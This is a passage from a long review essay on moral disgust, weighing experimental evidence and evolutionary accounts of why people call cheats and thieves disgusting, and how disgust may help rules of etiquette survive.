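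Chapman's later defence, *A Component Process Model of Disgust, Anger, and Moral Judgment*, cites an experiment in which people who used disgust words for offences that involved nothing physically disgusting also tended to choose disgusted faces, but were not especially likely to choose angry ones. She concludes that "disgusting" is not just another word for "infuriating". She is right that the experiment rules out a complete overlap, but anger words strongly predicted disgust words for these offences, and the disgusted face added only a little to that prediction.

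Chapman also notes that people who are easily disgusted condemn such offences more harshly, even after researchers allow for how easily they get angry. Piazza and colleagues reply that easily disgusted people judge many things more harshly, including other people's intelligence and the quality of paintings. This looks more like general negativity than a specific link between disgust and morality.

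### Other offences and other parts of the body

Most later studies have also found activity in the levator labii in response to moral offences, but how much depends on the offence. *Transgressions and expressions* recorded people's faces as they considered statements about good and bad behaviour. The levator labii responded most to violations of purity, meaning offences against sexual or bodily norms. According to Hawkins and colleagues, violations of fairness came next in that study of 39 people, and harm produced an angry expression instead.

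Not every study has found that moral violations produce the disgust face. In a set of four experiments with 183 people, physically disgusting pictures activated the facial muscle associated with disgust, but immoral ones, mostly scenes of harm, did not. A comparison of New Zealand, Britain and Hong Kong found no increase in the muscle's activity in the Hong Kong group, which counts against the view that the face is a fixed readout. In another study, 108 people looked at photographs of politicians, some accompanied by a description of a moral violation. They reported and showed more disgust at leaders of the opposing party, but the reports and the physiological measures did not correlate with each other. *Transgressions and expressions* supports a link between particular offences and particular faces, but *Many moral buttons or just one?* (2018), another study of facial expressions, argues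 against it. Its results favoured the view that perceived harm underlies all moral violations, although smiles did have a particular link with purity.

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that bodily offences (contaminants and purity violations) generally slow the heart, while social offences tend to speed it up, as anger does. One study of 40 people found roughly the opposite. They attribute this to the study's use of a story about parent-child incest, which participants may have seen as harmful. That may be right, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the result.

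Some of the better evidence for a shared response comes from studies of eating and the tongue. In three experiments with 105, 107 and 235 people, participants consumed less after watching films about moral violations, writing about them or hearing about one in a radio news story. In another experiment, researchers magnetically stimulated the part of the brain that controls the tongue while 13 people considered moral offences, and the tongue's responses weakened. Both effects are what one would expect from a system that protects the mouth, and neither would be much use as a signal to others. But the eating experiments did not control for anger, which may also reduce appetite, and the tongue experiment had a very small sample.

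### A brain pattern for disgust

Paul Rozin and colleagues responded to the Toronto study with a commentary in the same journal. According to the British Psychological Society, they warned that reactions to unfairness and toxins might share "just some common elements in the output system" and asked for studies that also measured feelings and contamination. Earlier studies had used brain imaging rather than facial expressions and concentrated on the insula, a region that responds to disgusting tastes. But the insula is also active in anger, anxiety and uncertainty, so activity there doesn't identify disgust.

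Gan, Zhou and colleagues, in *A neurofunctional signature of subjective disgust generalizes to oral distaste*, therefore looked for a pattern across the whole brain. Seventy-eight people in a scanner viewed pictures that varied in how disgusting they were and rated their disgust from 1 to 5. The researchers used machine learning to find the pattern of brain activity that best predicted the ratings. They then tested it on 30 new people in a preregistered test, and on two groups of 34 and 26 who had seen disgusting material in other studies. The pattern predicted disgust in every group, and did so better than any single brain region or network.

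The pattern also generalized, without retraining, to 30 people tasting something unpleasant and to 43 people receiving unfair offers in an ultimatum game. In *Rotten to the core*, their own account of the work, the researchers say this supports an evolutionary path from distaste through core disgust to moral disgust. The result shows that the three states resemble each other in living adults, but it doesn't show which came first. The same resemblance would appear if moral disgust were a learned extension with no evolutionary history of its own.

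The disgust pattern may respond to unfair offers only because they are unpleasant. Gan's team compared it with existing patterns for fear and for negative feelings in general. The three overlapped, and looked more alike when emotions were intense, but each was best at predicting its own target. For pictures, then, the disgust pattern captures more than unpleasantness. A stricter test for moral disgust would check whether it also tracks unfair offers better than the general pattern does.

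In an earlier experiment with 19 people, *Cross-modal representations of first-hand and vicarious pain, disgust and fairness* compared electric shocks and nasty tastes, adjusted to be about equally unpleasant for each person, with the ultimatum offers closest to them in unpleasantness. It found representations in the insula and the nearby cingulate cortex that were common to different kinds of bad experience, including pain. Nobody concludes from this alone that unfairness is co-opted pain, so common activity in these regions is also weak evidence for co-opted disgust. Gan's whole-brain pattern is better evidence and suggests that part of the response is shared, though some of the match at unfair offers may still come from unpleasantness.

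### Ginger and the moral stomach

Piazza and colleagues think researchers should look for nausea and gagging instead of faces. Royzman and his co-workers found that people did not report nausea, gagging or loss of appetite in response to violations that involved no possible source of infection. But people do not always notice their own bodily states, and an experiment that changed their nausea and tested whether their moral judgment changed too would be more convincing.

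Tracy, Steckler and Heltzel (2019), in *The physiological basis of psychological disgust and moral judgments*, did this with ginger, which reduces nausea. In the first of four studies, ginger made people less disgusted by things such as bodily fluids. This matters for the two defences that Daniel Kelly thinks merged, because it ties nausea to disgust at sources of infection even when nobody is about to eat them. In two further studies, people who had taken ginger judged purity violations less severely. In the remaining study, people who were more aware of their bodily sensations made harsher judgments than others did, but not when they had taken ginger.

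All these effects were limited to moderately severe purity offences, as the researchers had predicted. For those offences, the results support a shared response, because a facial signal should not depend on the state of the stomach. But a purity offence usually contains something physically disgusting, so ginger may have reduced ordinary disgust at that part of the story. The study therefore provides little evidence about cheating or embezzlement. A next step would be to give ginger to responders in the ultimatum game and see whether they become more willing to accept a dollar.

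The ginger result also seems to conflict with studies that made people disgusted before asking them for moral judgments. Piazza and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 50 such studies, which found that disgust made judgments harsher by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. The effect disappeared (-0.01) after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The two findings could both be right, because people may be able to disregard a foul smell in the laboratory that has nothing to do with the offence, whereas ginger reduces disgust at the offence itself. Still, other laboratories need to replicate ginger's effect on moral judgment before it can support strong conclusions.

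### "Ew" and "ugh"

In *Ew! Yuck! Ugh! Nonverbal vocalizations of pathogen and moral disgust*, Kamiloğlu, Meijer and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using the voice. They collected 1,000 spontaneous sounds of disgust, some at sources of infection and some at moral violations, and trained six machine-learning classifiers to tell the two apart by their acoustic properties. The classifiers scored 0.73 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means roughly that, given one sound of each kind, such a classifier would sort them correctly 73 per cent of the time. Two hundred human listeners could also tell the sounds apart, though not very well, getting 62 per cent right.

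In a second experiment, 680 listeners rated the pathogen sounds as more negative than the moral ones and as expressing a stronger urge to avoid something. This counts against the simplest version of the co-option story, in which a cheat sets off the same response as a maggot. But moral disgust might still be the same kind of response at a lower intensity, because a weaker "ew" would probably also sound less negative and less avoidant. Researchers could test this by comparing moral and pathogen sounds from people who report equally strong disgust, and by adding angry sounds to see whether the moral sounds are closer to anger or to pathogen disgust.

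For now, the voice is best seen as a partly shared signal. People respond to both kinds of offence with sounds that others recognise as disgust, but listeners can hear differences between them. What purpose the moral version serves, if any, is a separate dispute.

Withdrawal should be the clearest sign that the old drive is at work, but it has had little direct testing. Chapman acknowledges that only one study had tested whether moral disgust makes people avoid an offender, and it found that anger predicted avoidance while disgust did not. She points out that the question was whether people were "willing to go to some effort" to avoid the person, which may have suggested the more active response typical of anger.

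For offences that involve nothing physically disgusting, the parts of the disgust response compare as follows.

| Part of the response | Does it carry over? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raised lip or wrinkled nose | Often, but less reliably than at purity offences | The Toronto experiments; Hawkins and colleagues |
| Nausea | No good evidence; ginger affected only purity offences | Piazza and colleagues; Tracy and colleagues |
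| Reduced eating | Possibly, but anger could explain it | Hawkins and colleagues |
| Brain activity | In part | Gan and colleagues |
| Sounds | In part; moral sounds convey less avoidance | Kamiloğlu and colleagues |
| Withdrawal | Unclear; the one direct test favoured anger | Chapman |
| Sense of contamination | Perhaps, for serious crimes; untested for unfair offers | Ratings of a murderer's laundered sweater |

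## Disgust at cheats and thieves: adaptation or byproduct?

Shaking hands with a thief is no more dangerous than shaking hands with anyone else, yet people call thieves disgusting and sometimes wrinkle their noses at them. Explanations differ over how much of disgust's original defence against disease is still at work. Daniel Kelly thinks nearly all of it is, including the sense of contamination. Joshua Tybur and his collaborators think people have kept mainly the facial and vocal expressions, which they use to rally others against a wrongdoer. Rozin and Haidt attribute the response mostly to culture. Sceptics think people often use "disgusting" just as a strong word for "infuriating".

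The explanations also differ on how moral disgust originated. It is an adaptation if natural selection shaped disgust for use against wrongdoers, but if people direct disgust at wrongdoers only because they already had the emotion and could learn new targets for it, it is a byproduct, even if it is useful now.

### Disgust in the service of the tribe

Kelly's co-opt thesis is his further claim that disgust, once formed, came to motivate norm-following and to mark group boundaries. He builds on Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who argue that genes and culture evolved together and gave humans "tribal social instincts". People readily learn their group's norms, show that they belong, and watch whether others comply.

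Such instincts need a motive, because someone can know a rule and still want to break it. Kelly argues that as social life grew more complicated, disgust came to supply this motive for some norms. Disgust was easy to use this way because people start to feel it when they see it on others' faces, so a group can attach it to a new target without anyone having to explain why.

On this account, when disgust motivates people to follow a norm, it also leads them to think in terms of contamination. They avoid the forbidden act because it revolts them, and they see the person who commits it as tainted. They can come to see members of other groups the same way, and even those groups' flags and symbols. Kelly sensibly does not claim that every norm works this way, but this makes his thesis harder to test. If a theft provokes only anger, he can say that disgust was never the emotion behind the norm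 it broke.

Another difficulty is that Kelly's ingredients would produce disgust at wrongdoers even if that disgust had never helped anyone follow a norm. Children who catch disgust from adults' faces will learn to find thieves disgusting if adults make that face at thieves, just as they learn to find certain foods disgusting. A defender of the co-opt thesis therefore has to show that disgust spread to norms because it made people follow them. It is also unclear why adults would have started making that face at thieves.

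### Why people ban what disgusts them

Tybur, Lieberman and colleagues (2013), in *Disgust: Evolved Function and Structure*, point out that researchers tend to conflate two puzzles. One is why people condemn acts that disgust them, such as sex with a goat. The other is why people say they are disgusted by acts they condemn for other reasons, such as stealing $23 from a fund for orphans. Tybur and colleagues explain each separately, and admit that their ideas about morality are more exploratory than their ideas about infection and sex.

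Tybur's group starts from self-interest to explain why people condemn what disgusts them. Groups punish rule-breakers, so everyone has a stake in which rules the group adopts. A ban on adultery helps people who have settled with one partner, because it enlists the whole group against infidelity, but it hurts people who pursue many partners. The effects of a new rule are often hard to foresee, but someone who finds an act revolting was not going to do it anyway and would lose little if the group banned it. Tybur's group therefore proposes that the mind uses disgust to estimate how little a person would lose from a ban, then weighs this against other considerations, such as how many people agree, how important those people are, and whether anyone could enforce the rule.

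The best support comes from research on incest. Certain cues of kinship, such as years spent living together in childhood, predict both how averse people are to sex with a sibling and how strongly they condemn incest between other people. The group also cited experiments in which a foul smell or a bitter taste made moral judgments harsher, but the meta-analysis described earlier has since weakened that evidence.

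The argument also seems incomplete. People have no reason to resist a ban that doesn't burden them, but that doesn't give them a reason to campaign for it. The theory may better explain why rules against disgusting acts meet little opposition than why anyone proposes them.

### A signal to take sides

The orphans' fund needs a different explanation, and Tybur's group starts with the bystanders. When two people are in conflict, bystanders who split evenly between them make enemies of one another and prolong the fight. If almost everyone sides against the same person, the conflict harms the bystanders much less. So they benefit from knowing whom the others will condemn, and from showing whom they themselves condemn.

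A disgusted face would suit this purpose because people in different cultures recognise it quickly. Disgust also already influences judgments of wrongness, so an observer can infer that someone who grimaces at an act would like to see it punished. People can then make the same face at embezzlement, which involves nothing to avoid touching, and expect others to understand that they want it punished.

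If this is right, people should express moral disgust more when someone is there to see it. They should also have more reason to express it when others are unsure whose side they are on, as when the thief is their cousin, or when they fear that nobody else will join in. They should feel no particular reluctance to touch the thief.

Other researchers think moral disgust does serve avoidance, by marking people who may be dangerous. Tybur's group objects that people also report it when nobody is in danger, for example at an executive who refuses to sit next to a labourer on a train. Another possibility is that people want social distance from a condemned person, because that person's friends risk sharing the punishment. The group finds this more plausible, but points out that a grimace may show which side someone is on at least as well as moving away would.

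### What sexual disgust kept

The same group argues that natural selection also adapted disgust to the choice of sexual partners. The group thinks selection kept different parts of the original response in each case.

Sex with an unsuitable partner reduces reproductive success. Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene, and time spent on one partner can't be spent on another. A lack of attraction would stop someone from pursuing a poor match, but it would not stop the other person from pursuing them. Fear could make people freeze or flee unnecessarily, and anger could start a fight. Pathogen disgust already made people withdraw just out of reach, which was about the right response. It was also already connected to sex, since people have to suppress their disgust at other people's bodily fluids to have sex. Selection only had to increase this disgust,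 rather than reduce it, in response to signs such as kinship.

Sexual disgust therefore kept the withdrawal response and acquired new triggers. It also became more specific. A woman can hug her father without disgust, but a sexual advance from him would revolt her. People also report nausea at the thought of sex with a sibling, although there is nothing to vomit up. Tybur's group suggests that such physical overlap could be a byproduct, carried over without serving any purpose.

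According to the group, moral disgust kept the expression of physical disgust but lost most of the avoidance. The group cites studies in which people who reported moral disgust also reported anger and wanted to lash out at the offender. People also rarely say they are "grossed out" by a theft. This fits the facial and vocal studies, which found that moral offences produce a disgusted face more reliably than nausea. But it also fits the view that moral disgust is anger shown through the facial expression of disgust.

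### Culture, anger and side effects

In their reply, Rozin and Haidt accept that disgust expanded by taking on new functions but think the group's account leaves out most of that expansion. Many cultures have sacred objects, treat the body as a temple and worry about desecration. These ideas involve a sense of contagion but are clearly not about hygiene. Rozin and Haidt think cultural evolution attached disgust to them, and that genetic evolution for avoiding pathogens cannot explain this alone. They concede that how and when this happened remains to be described.

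They also object to how the group measures moral disgust. In its questionnaire, the Three Domains of Disgust Scale, people rate how disgusting they find acts such as shoplifting a candy bar or cheating to get good grades. Rozin and Haidt say such unfairness mainly provokes anger, so people who give high ratings may just be easily angered. They cite a 2012 study in which the moral items were more closely associated with anger than with disgust.

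If the scale simply measured anger, however, high scorers should be more aggressive. *Interrelations of Justice, Rejection, Provocation, and Moral Disgust Sensitivity* describes earlier research which found that higher moral disgust scores predicted less physical and verbal aggression and less approval of violence between partners. This is a problem for Rozin and Haidt, but it does not show that the scale measures disgust. People who are bothered by a stolen candy bar may be unusually scrupulous, which would probably also make them less aggressive.

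Debra Lieberman, a co-author of the 2013 paper, later wrote *Objection* with Carlton Patrick. The book's account of disgust has no obvious place for moral disgust. Embezzlement has no bearing on what is worth eating or touching, or on who is worth having sex with, so disgust at an embezzler would not count as disgust in the book's sense. Lieberman and Patrick are interested in how disgust influences morality. According to the Kirkus review, they argue that an inborn aversion to things like rotting food and diseased flesh shapes moral convictions, particularly about sex.

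Other researchers doubt that disgust has any special connection with morality. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, 400 people each read one of 40 short scenarios and rated their emotions and how good or bad the act was. Their moral judgments were strongly related to anger but not to disgust. In *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger*, Oaten, Stevenson and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 22 people and attributed the overlap between core and moral disgust to physically disgusting details in the stories they used.

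*Reevaluating Moral Disgust* reports four studies in which sensitivity to many feelings besides disgust also predicted harsh moral judgment. People who feel things strongly seem to judge more harshly. If so, the link between disgust and condemnation is a byproduct of a general tendency to react strongly and needs no separate evolutionary explanation.

These views lead to different expectations about an ordinary theft that involves nothing dirty.

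| View | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly's co-opt thesis | If the theft disgusts people, they avoid the thief and treat the thief's belongings as tainted, even in private | Strong disgust with no sense of contamination |
| Coordinating signal | People show disgust, especially before an audience, and others join in condemning the thief | Disgust that takes no account of the audience, or that recruits nobody |
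| Rozin and Haidt's cultural account | Mostly anger; real disgust is for sacrilege and impurity, as each culture defines them | The same disgust at theft in every culture, clearly distinct from anger |
| A word for anger | People who say they are disgusted behave as angry people do | Disgust and anger that lead to different behaviour |
| Byproduct | Disgust follows from learning or general sensitivity | Features that make sense only as a way of dealing with wrongdoers |

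Most of the experiments compare disgust with anger, so they bear mainly on the fourth row.

### Gossip and confrontation

Direct aggression, such as hitting or insulting an offender, may stop the offence but invites retaliation. Indirect aggression, such as gossip or exclusion, is safer because the target may never find out who was behind it. In *Disgust and Anger Relate to Different Aggressive Responses to Moral Violations*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2017) proposed that anger goes with direct aggression and disgust with indirect aggression. If so, anger should be stronger when people are victims themselves, since they have more reason to take the risk, and disgust should be stronger when the victim is someone else.

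In their first study, 201 people recruited online read about offences such as the theft of a bank card. Some participants read that the card was their own, and others that it belonged to someone else. They rated how well photographs of facial expressions matched their feelings, which avoided the ambiguous word "disgusted". When the victim was someone else, anger was 0.34 standard deviations lower and disgust was 0.25 standard deviations higher, although the difference in disgust was not statistically significant. When participants had to choose between the two expressions, 77 per cent chose anger.

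The second study used reports from daily life. Researchers had sent 1,252 people in the United States and Canada five prompts a day on their phones for three days, asking about moral and immoral events. Participants reported 174 immoral acts done to them and 347 they had witnessed. Victims reported slightly more anger than disgust, and witnesses reported more disgust than anger. This fits the proposal, but only as a claim about the balance between the two emotions, because disgust was also stronger when people were the victims, though the difference was smaller than for anger.

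Two further studies, of 819 and 347 people, measured what participants wanted to do. Participants who matched their feelings to the angry faces tended to want to confront or attack the offender, while those who matched them to the disgusted faces tended to want to gossip about or exclude him. This is the main evidence that moral disgust is not just another name for anger.

*Disgust, Anger, and Aggression* (Tybur, Molho and colleagues, 2020) replicated the result with 233 people from a Dutch university, who came to the laboratory for two sessions a week apart. Participants read about a man at a party who flicks cigarette ash onto a pile of jackets, ruining either the participant's jacket or someone else's. Anger was again associated with direct aggression and disgust with indirect aggression. Participants felt more anger when the ruined jacket was their own and more disgust when it was someone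 else's.

But another prediction failed. If anger commits people to a confrontation, strong people should get angry more readily because they have less to fear from a fight, and attractive people should too because they have more to offer as allies. The researchers measured strength with a grip device and had other people rate photographs for attractiveness. Neither trait was related to anger, disgust or the desire for aggression. This leaves the main finding intact but casts some doubt on the evolutionary reasoning that led the researchers to expect it.

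*Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* found a less clear division. People who felt more disgust had stronger motives to gossip, but anger went with stronger punishment of every kind. Fan, Molho and colleagues (2025), in *Linking anger and disgust to motives and anticipations of aggression*, found a similar pattern among 1,231 Japanese adults, who compared their feelings with recordings of wordless angry and disgusted sounds. Disgust predicted indirect aggression (a standardised coefficient of 0.17) but not direct aggression (0.03). Anger predicted both (0.26 and 0.32), so it predicted the desire to gossip better than disgust did. Disgust was also no stronger when the victim was someone else.

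Disgust, then, differs from anger in that it does not add to the desire for a fight. It is not the special motive for gossip that the original proposal suggested. Even the difference in desire for a fight depends on the method. The largest study that Fan and colleagues list, with 17,774 people in several countries, found no difference between the two emotions. But it only asked people to say yes or no to emotion words, which Fan and colleagues consider a poor way to tell the emotions apart. They are probably right, since responses to anger and disgust words tend to correlate even when ratings of faces do not.

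An emotion that began as withdrawal would naturally lead people to avoid a fight, so these results fit both Kelly's thesis and the signalling account. They don't show whether anyone felt contaminated. Gossiping about a thief doesn't protect the gossiper from contamination, and it isn't by itself evidence that others will join in.

### What onlookers make of a disgusted face

Liu and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Bad People Alert*, asked what a disgusted expression signals to other people that an angry one does not. They suspected that anger is about what someone did, while disgust is about what sort of person would do it. *Beyond Purity* had already found this pattern in people's own reactions. Cruelty to an animal, which suggests a bad character, provoked more disgust and less anger than domestic abuse.

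In the first experiment, 224 people imagined being new in a job and overhearing a colleague, Robert, talk about someone who had done something wrong. Robert said he was either disgusted or angry, and a photograph showed the matching facial expression. Participants were not told what the offence was. When Robert was disgusted, 73 per cent thought he was mainly condemning the person's character rather than the harm done, compared with 32 per cent when he was angry. Participants also saw disgust, more than anger, as a warning to others about the offender, and they expected a disgusted Robert to be less close to that person and less likely to make up with them.

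The second experiment, with 328 people, made it clearer that the colleague was not the victim. Participants chose between character and harm much as before, with 59 per cent choosing character after disgust and 22 per cent after anger. Other results did not repeat. Participants no longer read disgust as more of a warning than an appeal to care about the harm, and they thought the disgusted and angry colleagues equally likely to blame the offence on the offender's nature. Liu and Giner-Sorolla also found no sign that disgust survives an apology better than anger, which they had expected because an apology does not change a bad character.

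Participants also rated whether they themselves would avoid the offender. On a seven-point scale, the average was nearly the same when the colleague showed disgust (4.01) as when he showed anger (3.94). This result matters more for a theory about recruiting others than what people infer about Robert. But the experiment had no condition in which the colleague showed no emotion, so both expressions may have put people off the offender equally.

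In Fan and colleagues' second study, 930 Japanese adults read about a witness to an offence who made an angry sound, a disgusted sound or no sound. They expected more confrontation from the angry witness than from the disgusted one (4.05 compared with 3.30 on a seven-point scale). They expected equal amounts of gossip and exclusion from both (4.00), and less from the silent witness (3.27). The participants therefore took a disgusted sound to mean that the witness disapproved but was less likely than an angry witness to confront the offender. That could be useful to someone looking for allies, but the study measured what participants expected of the witness, not what they would do themselves.

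If selection favoured the signal, the signal should also have benefited the people who sent it. Kupfer and Tybur (2023), in *Third-party punishers who express emotions are trusted more*, tested for one such benefit in three experiments with 1,711 people. One player, the dictator, could share 30 cents with another or keep it all. A third player saw the dictator keep the money and responded. A fourth then decided how much of another 30 cents to entrust to the third player, knowing that the amount would triple and that the third player might return some or none of it.

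People entrusted an average of 17.7 cents to the third player when that player had expressed disgust, 17.8 when the player had expressed anger, and 12.9 when there was no expression. In the second experiment, angry players received 19.3 cents and disgusted ones 16.7, while those who had instead paid to fine the dictator received 11.5. In the third, players who fined the dictator and also expressed an emotion received 16.8 cents, compared with 13.5 for those who only imposed the fine.

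Expressing disapproval of a selfish person can therefore benefit the person who expresses it, at least among strangers playing for small sums. But expressing anger was as beneficial as expressing disgust in all three experiments. The trust game supports the idea that condemning others can improve a person's reputation, but it does little to explain why humans would have needed disgust for this when they already had anger. A better explanation, suggested by the Japanese results, is probably that expressing disgust lets people condemn others without threatening them. In the first trust experiment, people rated the disgusted player as less aggressive and slightly more trustworthy than the angry one, but these differences did not appear in the second.

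### Present use and past selection

Even if all these findings held up perfectly, and a disgusted face led everyone to shun a thief and made the person showing it more popular, it would not follow that natural selection shaped disgust for that purpose. The same is true of the greeting display of Gould and Vrba's hyenas. The human case is harder in one way, because people learn. Anyone who notices that others treat a disgusted face as disapproval can start using it to disapprove, and children can copy the habit. Experiments on adults would then give the same results whether people had used disgust this way for a few hundred years or a few hundred thousand.

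Evidence from other cultures and from children is of limited help in deciding whether this disgust is an adaptation or a byproduct. A similar pattern appears in Japan and the Netherlands, so it is unlikely to be a purely local custom, but useful habits can spread widely or arise independently in many places. Tybur's group notes that children as young as six call unfair and harmful acts disgusting and choose disgusted faces to match them, but by that age they have heard adults talk this way for years.

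Evidence that moral disgust is an adaptation would have to show features that it needs and that core disgust and ordinary learning would not provide. Research on incest offers an example of such evidence. The number of years someone lived with a sibling is a sensible cue for an evolved mechanism to use, and few parents teach their children to base their disgust at incest on it. Nobody has found equally strong evidence of this kind for disgust at theft, so for now the case for adaptation is stronger for sexual disgust than for moral disgust.

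The signalling account can be tested. Researchers could tell participants that a thief is their friend, and vary whether onlookers already know that the participants disapprove of the theft. If disgust is a way of declaring a side, participants should show more of it when their loyalty is in doubt, and the increase should be larger than for anger or sadness. Another experiment could let onlookers pay to punish the thief after seeing an angry, disgusted or neutral witness. If disgust leads no more of them to punish than anger does, the account doesn't explain why people would show disgust rather than anger. Positive results would support the account but wouldn't prove that this use of disgust was selected for, because people can also learn when to show whose side they are on. The case for selection would be stronger if young children did the same before they could have learned it from adults.

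Kelly's thesis needs a different test, because he expects disgust to work even when nobody is watching. Researchers could offer people, in private, two laundered sweaters, one that had belonged to an embezzler and one that had belonged to someone they disliked just as much for a blameless reason, such as being boring. If people disliked both sweaters equally, dislike of the owner would explain their reaction to the embezzler's sweater, and there would be no sign that the norm against stealing had brought contamination thinking with it.

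## Table manners: why rules against disgusting acts survive

Theft isn't disgusting in itself, so anyone who thinks disgust came to enforce the rule against it has to explain how the two became connected. A rule against spitting at the table needs no such explanation, because people already find other people's spit disgusting. The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that this disgust helps the rule last. If he is right, rules against disgusting acts will gradually make up more of a society's manners, because people drop other rules faster. Disgust would then come to support many norms through cultural selection, without any genetic change.

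### Erasmus and the boys

In 1530 the Dutch scholar Erasmus published a handbook of manners for boys. According to Digital History's *Private Life*, he told them to eat with three fingers instead of the whole hand, to wipe their spoons before passing them to a neighbour, and not to put half-eaten food back on their plates or blow their noses on the tablecloth. Other rules had nothing to do with food or bodily fluids. Boys were not to walk too fast or too slowly, and ArtsJournal's *The Original Miss Manners* quotes a warning not to stagger "in the theatrical manner favoured by bishops and Swiss soldiers".

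The book is an important source for the sociologist Norbert Elias's *The Civilizing Process* (1939), a history of how Europeans became stricter about eating, spitting and relieving themselves. Etiquipedia's *Review of The Civilizing Process* explains that people came to find distasteful what had not bothered their medieval ancestors. In 1558 the Italian writer Giovanni Della Casa still thought it necessary to tell honourable men not to relieve themselves in company, or to hold up something stinking for a companion to smell. As Kelly summarises Elias, disgust also marked the divisions between social classes.

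Nichols asks why some of these rules lasted and others did not. His answer is affective resonance, the idea that norms survive better when they forbid acts that already upset people. In his 2002 paper *On the Genealogy of Norms*, he reports that sixteenth-century etiquette rules against disgusting acts were "much more likely to survive" than other etiquette rules of the time.

The comparison requires judging whether breaking each rule would disgust people and whether the rule is still part of good manners. The ban on blowing one's nose on the tablecloth meets both criteria, while the advice about bishops and Swiss soldiers meets neither.

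Nichols makes a claim only about what happened to the rules after Erasmus wrote them down. He does not claim that disgust created them, and Erasmus could have had any number of reasons for recording them.

### How a small advantage adds up

Even if disgust only slightly improved a rule's chance of surviving each generation, rules against disgusting acts would make up a growing share of those that remain. Suppose a society starts with 50 rules against disgusting acts and 50 other rules, and adds no new ones. If each generation keeps 98 per cent of the first kind and 95 per cent of the second (these rates are invented), then after *n* generations there will be 50 × 0.98ⁿ rules of the first kind and 50 × 0.95ⁿ of the second.

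| Generations | Rules against disgusting acts | Other rules | Share against disgusting acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 49 | 47.5 | 51% |
| 10 | 40.9 | 29.9 | 58% |
| 20 | 33.4 | 17.9 | 65% |

Nobody would notice the change after one generation. But after 20 generations, roughly the time since Erasmus, nearly two thirds of the remaining rules concern disgusting acts, even though people have not become more easily disgusted.

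If each generation also invents one rule against a disgusting act and one other rule, the totals eventually settle at 50 and 20. At that point, each generation loses one rule of each kind (2 per cent of 50 and 5 per cent of 20), which equals the number it adds. Rules against disgusting acts then make up 71 per cent of the total, even though people invent both kinds equally often. So a code of manners full of rules against disgusting acts doesn't show that disgust inspired the people who wrote it.

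### Spitting in the glass

Nichols also has an explanation for why people would keep these rules. According to *Sentimental Rules*, Metapsychology's review of his 2004 book, he thinks that to fully judge an act morally wrong, people need both a rule against it and an emotional reaction to it. Tax evasion breaks a rule but provokes little emotion, so people don't feel it's especially wrong.

He tested this idea using developmental psychology's distinction between moral and conventional rules. In experiments that Kelly describes, people treated pulling someone's hair as a moral offence. They thought it was serious and wrong everywhere, whatever those in charge might say, and they gave the harm it did as the reason. They treated wearing pyjamas to school as a breach of convention, which was less serious and wrong only where a rule forbade it.

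In *Norms with feeling* (2002), Nichols found that people distinguished disgusting breaches of etiquette, such as spitting at the table, from ordinary breaches of convention in the same ways that they distinguish moral offences. In one example, a dinner guest spits into his own glass before drinking from it. This harms nobody else, so harm cannot easily explain why people would treat it like a moral offence such as hair-pulling, and Nichols argues that they do so because it disgusts them.

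This would help a rule to survive. If people think that spitting in a glass is wrong whatever the host says, a more relaxed host will find it harder to abolish the rule than if they think it is wrong only because the host forbids it.

Kelly doubts that Nichols has a clean distinction to explain. He cites research by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues in which many people gave the "moral" response to acts that harmed nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag or eating the family dog. Kelly and his co-authors also found that judgments about harm could depend on the circumstances. Some people accepted whipping sailors found drunk on duty in some scenarios but not in others. The features of the moral response (seriousness, generality and independence from authority) occurred together less often than psychologists had supposed. Even in Nichols's work, participants disagreed about the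 guest who spat in his glass.

The flag and dog cases are a bigger problem for the psychologists who tied moral judgment to harm and rights than for Nichols, who would expect people to moralise a disgusting act. The disagreement over the glass case might support his view if the people who judged the act most harshly were also the most disgusted. The sailor case is harder for him to explain. If an upsetting, harmful act can seem acceptable in one setting and not in another, emotion and a rule are not enough to produce a judgment that holds everywhere.

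Affective resonance could still be true without the moral/conventional distinction, because it requires only that people be more reluctant to give up rules against acts that upset them than other rules.

### Catching disgust from a face

Rules survive only if children learn them. Kelly's account of facial expressions suggests how children might learn the disgust along with the rule. He argues that the gape began as a way of getting bad food out of the mouth and later became a signal. Someone who sees another person gape at a piece of meat can avoid the meat without tasting it. People catch disgust easily. Recognising it in someone else makes them readier to feel it and sometimes disgusts them too. Over generations, groups can come to differ widely in what disgusts them.

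A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts Kelly's account with a model based on the economist Robert Frank's work, in which hard-to-fake expressions convince others that a person is committed to acting in a certain way. Kelly's account is more cooperative, since everyone benefits if their neighbours avoid infection.

The reviewer thinks Kelly exaggerates how often people catch disgust from others. An observer may copy someone's disgusted expression without noticing, and may even feel a little disgust, but still not treat the object as disgusting. A guest can see that his host hates oysters and go on eating them. The reviewer accepts that children adopt their caregivers' reactions, and that extreme expressions may affect adults similarly. The concession about children matters more here than the objection, because people mostly learn table manners as children.

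The reviewer also objects that catching disgust from others explains how it spreads but not how it starts. Kelly suggests that disgust at a food could extend to the people who eat it, but that would not explain most norms. He also suggests that disgust might respond to anything abnormal, but eclipses are abnormal and disgust nobody. And people could just as well respond to a broken norm with shock, anger or embarrassment.

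Nichols doesn't face this problem with table manners because saliva, mucus and half-chewed food are already disgusting, so a parent's grimace only has to reinforce the reaction. But this solution doesn't work for embezzlement, which involves nothing dirty, so Kelly's co-opt thesis still needs another answer.

### Rats, chicken burgers and retelling

Researchers can study whether disgust helps people remember things and pass them on, although they cannot repeat five centuries of etiquette as an experiment. Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001), in *Emotional Selection in Memes*, used urban legends to do this, stories people tell as having happened to a friend of a friend.

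In their first study, 63 students at Duke University rated 112 legends. When the researchers controlled for how plausible, entertaining and informative each legend was, students were more willing to pass on the disgusting ones (standardised coefficient 0.27, compared with 0.49 for interest and 0.34 for plausibility). But disgust made no significant difference when they considered only emotions, so the result depends on the controls.

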